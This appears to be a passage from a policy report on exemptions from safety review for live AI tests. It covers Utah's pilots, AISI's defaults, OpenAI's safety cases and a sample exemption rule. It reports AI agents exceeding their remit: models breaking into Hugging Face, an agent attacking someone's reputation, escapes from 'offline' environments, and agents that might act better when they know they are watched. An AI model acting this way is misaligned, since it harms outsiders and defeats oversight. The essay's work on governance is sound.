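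Counting only the organiser's delays leaves out the costs to outsiders. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of roughly 17,600 agent actions after OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack from a test it hadn't joined, while OpenAI got the benefit of any time saved by lighter checks. An organiser that ignores such costs will therefore tend to ask for less review than outsiders would want, even if its risk estimate is honest.

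## How could an exemption be written, and who would apply it?

The most useful exemption would spare a test the full review but keep a short check that the test qualifies, since only a quick check is likely to be worth the effort. Nobody seems to have written such a rule for live tests of AI. Other fields have tried most of the parts, but we can only infer how those parts would work together for AI.

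### A list or a threshold

A rule can list the kinds of test it exempts, or it can exempt any test whose estimated risk falls below a threshold.

If the exemption is written as a list, organisers can usually tell within minutes whether they qualify, and an auditor can check their answer later. The NIH's biosafety exemptions work this way. But people write lists with current systems in mind. "Chatbots" would have been a sensible entry in 2023, but might now cover an assistant that can open accounts and send email.

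A threshold can cover tests that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to measure the risk before the first run. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds raise a similar measurement problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

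A forecast of how much a test will bother strangers is much less reliable than perplexity, which a developer can at least calculate. The forecast would also come from the organiser who wants the exemption.

On balance, a list seems better, provided it describes what the system can reach rather than what kind of product it is. A criterion such as "cannot send messages to anyone outside the test" will still mean the same thing when models improve. The list can then include thresholds as secondary limits, like the NIH's 10-litre limit for organisms it already considers low-risk.

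### Who confirms that a test qualifies

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | Knows the set-up and can decide at once | Wants the test to go ahead, and may not notice a mistaken assumption |
| A colleague outside the project | Understands the technology and can answer the same day | Has the same employer, and may not want to hold up a friend |
| A board | Is more independent, and more likely to ask how recipients would feel | Can take weeks, and may lack security expertise |
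| A regulator | Can see every organiser's tests and enforce a refusal | Has few staff, so tests would have to queue |

A rule can combine these approaches. US device rules, for example, let an ethics board judge a sponsor's claim and let the FDA overrule the board. For AI, a colleague with the authority to refuse could decide before the test, and a regulator could check a sample afterwards. The colleague would catch ordinary mistakes quickly, and would have a reason to be careful because the regulator might check the decision.

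Large developers may soon also be able to have independent evaluators inside the company confirm exemptions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they host evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Such an evaluator could confirm an exemption almost as fast as a colleague, without depending on the developer for a career.

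OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi says OpenAI chose good assessors but the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. It can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The assessors' job is to examine models and safeguards during training and internal use, so OpenAI would have to expand their role before they could approve live tests. A start-up with ten employees is unlikely to host outside assessors.

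### Silence as consent

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk test usually counts as approved if officials don't respond within 30 days. This prevents delays and encourages officials to read the riskiest plans first. But an organiser who hears nothing can't tell whether an official read the plan and liked it or never opened it.

Utah requires express approval for some steps and treats silence as approval for others. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Authorized AI Pilots* describes agreements with two health systems under which no pilot can begin without the state's written approval. But once a pilot is running, a complete request to move to the next phase counts as approved if the state doesn't answer within 30 business days. A later phase may be riskier than the start, because in Utah's other pilots a new phase usually means that clinicians check fewer cases before they reach patients. Treating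 silence as approval would be safer for renewing an unchanged test with a clean record.

### Public or private records

With public registration, outsiders can find out whom to contact. Scott Shambaugh had nobody to complain to when an agent attacked his reputation. A register entry with an email address would have helped him, provided the agent's operator had registered. A register would also show when ten organisers are about to test agents on the same target.

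Organisers have some good reasons to keep a test private. A company may not want competitors to know what it is building. Telling people about a test can also change how they behave, which is why the Minnesota researchers didn't warn the Linux maintainers. An agent with internet access could look up its own test and then behave better than it otherwise would.

A register could list the organiser, dates, general purpose and a contact, and keep technical details private. Utah's public record goes further by listing the rules the state has set aside and what each company promised in return. If a regulator or professional board objects to a pilot, the state publishes the objection next to its own reply.

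A commentary in SC Media borrows an idea from software deployment and recommends a "receipt" for every evaluation, because a buyer may learn months later that the evaluator had misconfigured the test. The private part of the record should show which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed.

### How an exemption ends

The simplest way to prevent an exemption from continuing after its reasons no longer hold is to tie it to one configuration, so that it ends if the model, tools or safeguards change. Under that rule, AISI's old judgement about internet access would have lapsed with each new model. But companies update models often, and a customer who rents one may not hear about every update. A less strict version could let the test continue if somebody outside the project confirms that the change adds no access or relevant capability.

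Organisers can also make access expire automatically, so it ends even if nobody remembers to withdraw it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), written for leaders who authorise higher-risk AI testing, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

A cap on the total number of similar tests addresses risks that add up across organisers. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious event, and a regulator wants the chance of at least one event to stay below 5%. The chance that n independent runs all avoid such an event is 0.999^n, which stays above 95% for up to 51 runs, so all organisers would have to share those 51 runs. In practice nobody would know the true rate, so the cap would be a rough judgement. It might also give an advantage to whoever registered first.

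An exemption can also end automatically after a near miss. In Utah, the agreement with Expect Fitness, which offers pelvic floor therapy, returns the platform to full review by a therapist after any adverse event. A rule based on near misses would take effect earlier, but it would give organisers a reason not to report them. One answer is to let organisers who report a near miss regain the exemption quickly, and to punish concealment much more heavily. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the voluntary US practices, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents. Organisers could be required to make the same checks before they regain an exemption.

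Random audits deter frequent users of an exemption more than occasional users. If an auditor checks 5% of exempt tests, an organiser who misdescribes a single test will probably get away with it. If the organiser misdescribes 20 tests, the auditor has about a 64% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^20).

### An override for unusual cases

Even a well-written list of exempt tests will sometimes include one that it shouldn't. US environmental law has an override for this problem. The National Environmental Policy Act, as Congress amended it in 2023, limits categorical exclusions to kinds of action that "normally" have no significant effect on the environment. Agencies have traditionally made an exception for "extraordinary circumstances", in which a normally excluded action might have a significant effect. The agency then has to assess the action.

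An override is only useful if somebody considers whether it applies, and APHIS failed to do this properly for engineered bentgrass. The exceptions to its exemption included field trials of new species or novel modifications that raised new issues, and the grass fit that description fairly well.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster also followed an exclusion. In April 2009, the Minerals Management Service approved BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico under a categorical exclusion, without a separate environmental assessment. The well blew out a year later, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The agency had studied the wider drilling programme, and an assessment of this one well might not have predicted the blowout. But hacking tests with open internet access, like the drilling projects this exclusion covered, nearly always go well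 and occasionally go very badly.

In a live AI test, unusual circumstances might include an unreleased model, disabled safeguards, vulnerable users or a task the agent may be unable to complete. Somebody has to check for these before each test. An override is unlikely to work if organisers can exempt themselves, because the only person who could use it is the one who wants to start the test.

### Utah's pilots

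Utah comes closest to reducing review as evidence accumulates. Its Department of Commerce signs agreements that waive specific rules, mostly on professional licensing, while a company tests an AI product.

On 2 October 2026 the state signed one with August AI, whose app will authorise routine refills of medicines that adults already take. The app can't start a treatment, change a dose or prescribe anything outside a fixed list of non-controlled medicines. Review then lightens in three phases:

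1. A licensed provider checks each of the first 250 refills before it reaches the patient.
2. A provider checks each of the next 1,000 afterwards.
3. Providers then spot-check at least 5% of refills in every class of medicine.

The company needs written approval for each new phase. At first, a patient can have no more than three AI refills of a medicine in a row before seeing a human provider. A new side effect, a dangerous interaction or any sign of suicidal thinking stops the refill and sends the case to a provider. The company must report adverse events within 24 hours.

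The numbers of refills seem reasonable for detecting common errors. If 250 refills produced no serious error, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below about 1.2%, and 1,250 clean refills would put it below about 0.24%. Both samples are too small to reliably detect a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, so the stopping rules and the fixed list of medicines have to protect against reactions that rare.

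August AI's pilot had not begun by mid-October, so the best evidence of how the phases work comes from a similar pilot by Doctronic. Doctronic's agreement took effect in October 2025, and a week before its one-year term ended, a practitioner was still authorising every renewal. The state had not approved a move to the second phase for any group of medicines, and an amendment had made the threshold stricter and removed two medicines from the list. Full review can evidently continue if the results don't satisfy the state, although a company might object that a year of full review has saved doctors no work.

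A demonstration period can last up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. The state can end an agreement at any time for any reason, and the law requires it to audit how participants use their AI.

Utah's approach would be hard to copy for agents on the open internet. Refills are much alike, so 250 good ones are decent evidence about the next, whereas two runs of an agent may have little in common. The people most at risk in Utah are also patients, whom the company can identify and warn, and the main outsiders are pharmacists, who learn that the refill came from an AI. These pilots also still go through review. Utah officials examine the plan before the state relaxes a licensing rule, much as US regulators do before they exempt a carmaker from a design standard.

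### AISI's new default

Utah starts with heavy review and relaxes it. AISI has instead limited what a test can do without approval. Its cyber tests used to have internet access by default, but staff now have to justify turning it on.

After the July incident, AISI committed to changes in three areas, and it made them a condition of resuming its highest-risk evaluations. On 1 October 2026, AISI reported that it had made them:

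- **Access:** its cyber tests get the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already had.
- **Monitoring:** a system watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Design:** staff assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

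AISI also says its teams have been working on how they make decisions about risk during evaluations, and that this is only the first phase of the work.

If staff have to argue for internet access, fewer tests will be live, and fewer organisers will need an exemption. The change also shifts the burden of proof. Under the old default, somebody had to notice that internet access had become dangerous, and nobody did in time.

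This makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Staff could also start routinely copying old justifications into new forms, so written justifications need expiry dates just as exemptions do.

The monitoring has to be largely automatic because these runs are long. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve the Zero Energy network. Nobody can watch a screen attentively for that long, and Uber's operators couldn't do it reliably even for the length of a single drive.

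These are AISI's rules for its own tests. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI wants to help establish best practice, which could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### OpenAI's safety cases

For frontier training, OpenAI has proposed something close to the opposite of an exemption. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.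 Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls them an aspiration because it will be hard to make the argument as rigorous for an AI model as for a nuclear plant.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI's procedure should work:

1. The team behind the run explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
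3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, OpenAI pauses every affected run.

The proposal sets no minimum run size, so even a short frontier run would need documentation. A team could perhaps reuse most of an earlier safety case for a very similar run, but it would still have to explain why the two were similar. The proposal therefore leaves little room for an exemption based on negligible impact.

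The dissent report would be worth copying for small tests too. It takes one colleague some time, and being assigned to disagree is socially much easier than volunteering an objection.

The proposal also has gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that it covers only this type of training, not deployment, where many live tests take place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, partly fills this gap. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff and another before public release. But each review applies to a stage, so a pilot that starts after a model has entered that stage might not get its own review.

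The people with a veto also work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so its reviews aren't a formality. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI says its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared standards so that careful companies don't lose out. Until those standards exist, reviewers who use their veto will put their own employer at a disadvantage.

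### A sample rule

The rule below is only an illustration. It covers safety review, and any ethics review would still apply.

> A live test is exempt from full safety review if it meets five conditions. First, the system cannot contact or pay people outside the test, or change anything that belongs to them, except through a purchase or booking that a participant approves individually. Second, the system does not pose as a human. Third, the developer's usual safeguards are on, and the task does not involve attacking computers. Fourth, somebody outside the project, with the authority to refuse, has tried the blocked routes and confirmed the first three conditions in writing. Fifth, the organiser has publicly registered the test with a contact address, and keeps a private record of the model, tools, permissions and safeguards. The exemption ends after six months, when anything in the private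 record changes, or when the system breaks one of the first three conditions, even if no harm results. Tests with the same set-up can involve no more than 1,000 participants in total. A regulator audits one test in 20. The regulator or the person who confirms the test can require a full review if the circumstances are unusual.

The 1,000 participants, six months and one in 20 are arbitrary, and a real regulator would adjust them with experience.

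#### A shopping assistant with 50 consenting users

Suppose a start-up's assistant searches for products and asks the user before it buys anything. It fails the first condition if it can visit any website, because it could register a free email account and write to anyone. It passes if the start-up restricts it to a list of shops and blocks its access to their contact forms.

The assistant tells users that it is an AI, and it runs on an ordinary commercial model with the filters on. A colleague spends an hour trying to make it send a message, fails, and signs the form. The start-up registers the test and can begin it the same day.

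The answer becomes doubtful if one of the shops is a marketplace for second-hand goods. Asking a private seller whether a bicycle is still available is harmless, but the rule requires a full review if the assistant can send that question. The assistant could also use the same message box to invent a rival offer and push the price down. A tool that could send only three fixed questions would probably be safe enough, and a regulator could add it to the list of exceptions.

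#### An agent that emails 100 strangers

This test fails the first condition, so it needs a full review whatever the emails contain. A full review seems right if the agent is trying to talk 100 recently bereaved people into buying something, but excessive if it is asking 100 restaurants about their opening hours at Christmas. The rule treats both tests the same because it depends only on access. A reviewer could tell them apart in half a day, and could approve the restaurant test on the condition that the agent writes only to the listed addresses, once each, and names a person the restaurants can complain to.

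The rule is probably too lenient if a member of staff presses "send". The test then arguably passes the first condition because the agent itself contacts nobody, but strangers still receive the same 100 emails. The Reddit experiment showed that human approval is weak protection here. The rule could count any message that an AI writes for a person to send, but it would then cover every salesperson who drafts a letter with a chatbot. It is hard to think of a wording that would cover the test but not the salesperson.

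#### A frontier cyber agent with open internet access

The agent can reach almost anyone, its task is to attack computers, and its filters are off, so it fails the first and third conditions. The rule's result is clearest in this case.

A prompt forbidding the agent to touch anything except its targets would not count towards the first condition, because that condition concerns what the system can do. *Securing AI testing environments* similarly warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Replacing the open connection with a short list of approved sites would make the test much safer, but the test would still fail the third condition.

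A reviewer could avoid long delays by approving the test environment in advance. Each new model would then need only a judgement about what it might do there.

#### The same agent offline

If the isolation works, the agent can't affect outsiders, so the test isn't live. The rule then doesn't apply, and nobody outside the project has to look at the test.

That answer is fine for a sealed simulation but would have been badly wrong for Irregular's exercises, which were live even though everybody involved believed they were offline. The rule relies on the organisers to know whether their test is live.

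One possible fix is to treat any test that fails the third condition as live until someone outside the project has tried to escape the test environment. A simple connection check would probably have been enough at Irregular, but finding unknown flaws takes determined attacks, such as those OpenAI's strongest models make on its training systems.

Using AI in this way carries its own risk, so the US practices advise it only where actions outside the task couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA. They also suggest planting decoys that reveal when an agent has gained access it shouldn't have, so that the organisers can still respond if containment fails.

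The sample rule is weakest on how hard somebody has to try to escape the environment before it counts as offline. A week of failed escape attempts is good evidence about the models that made them, but the organisers usually built the environment to test a newer model.
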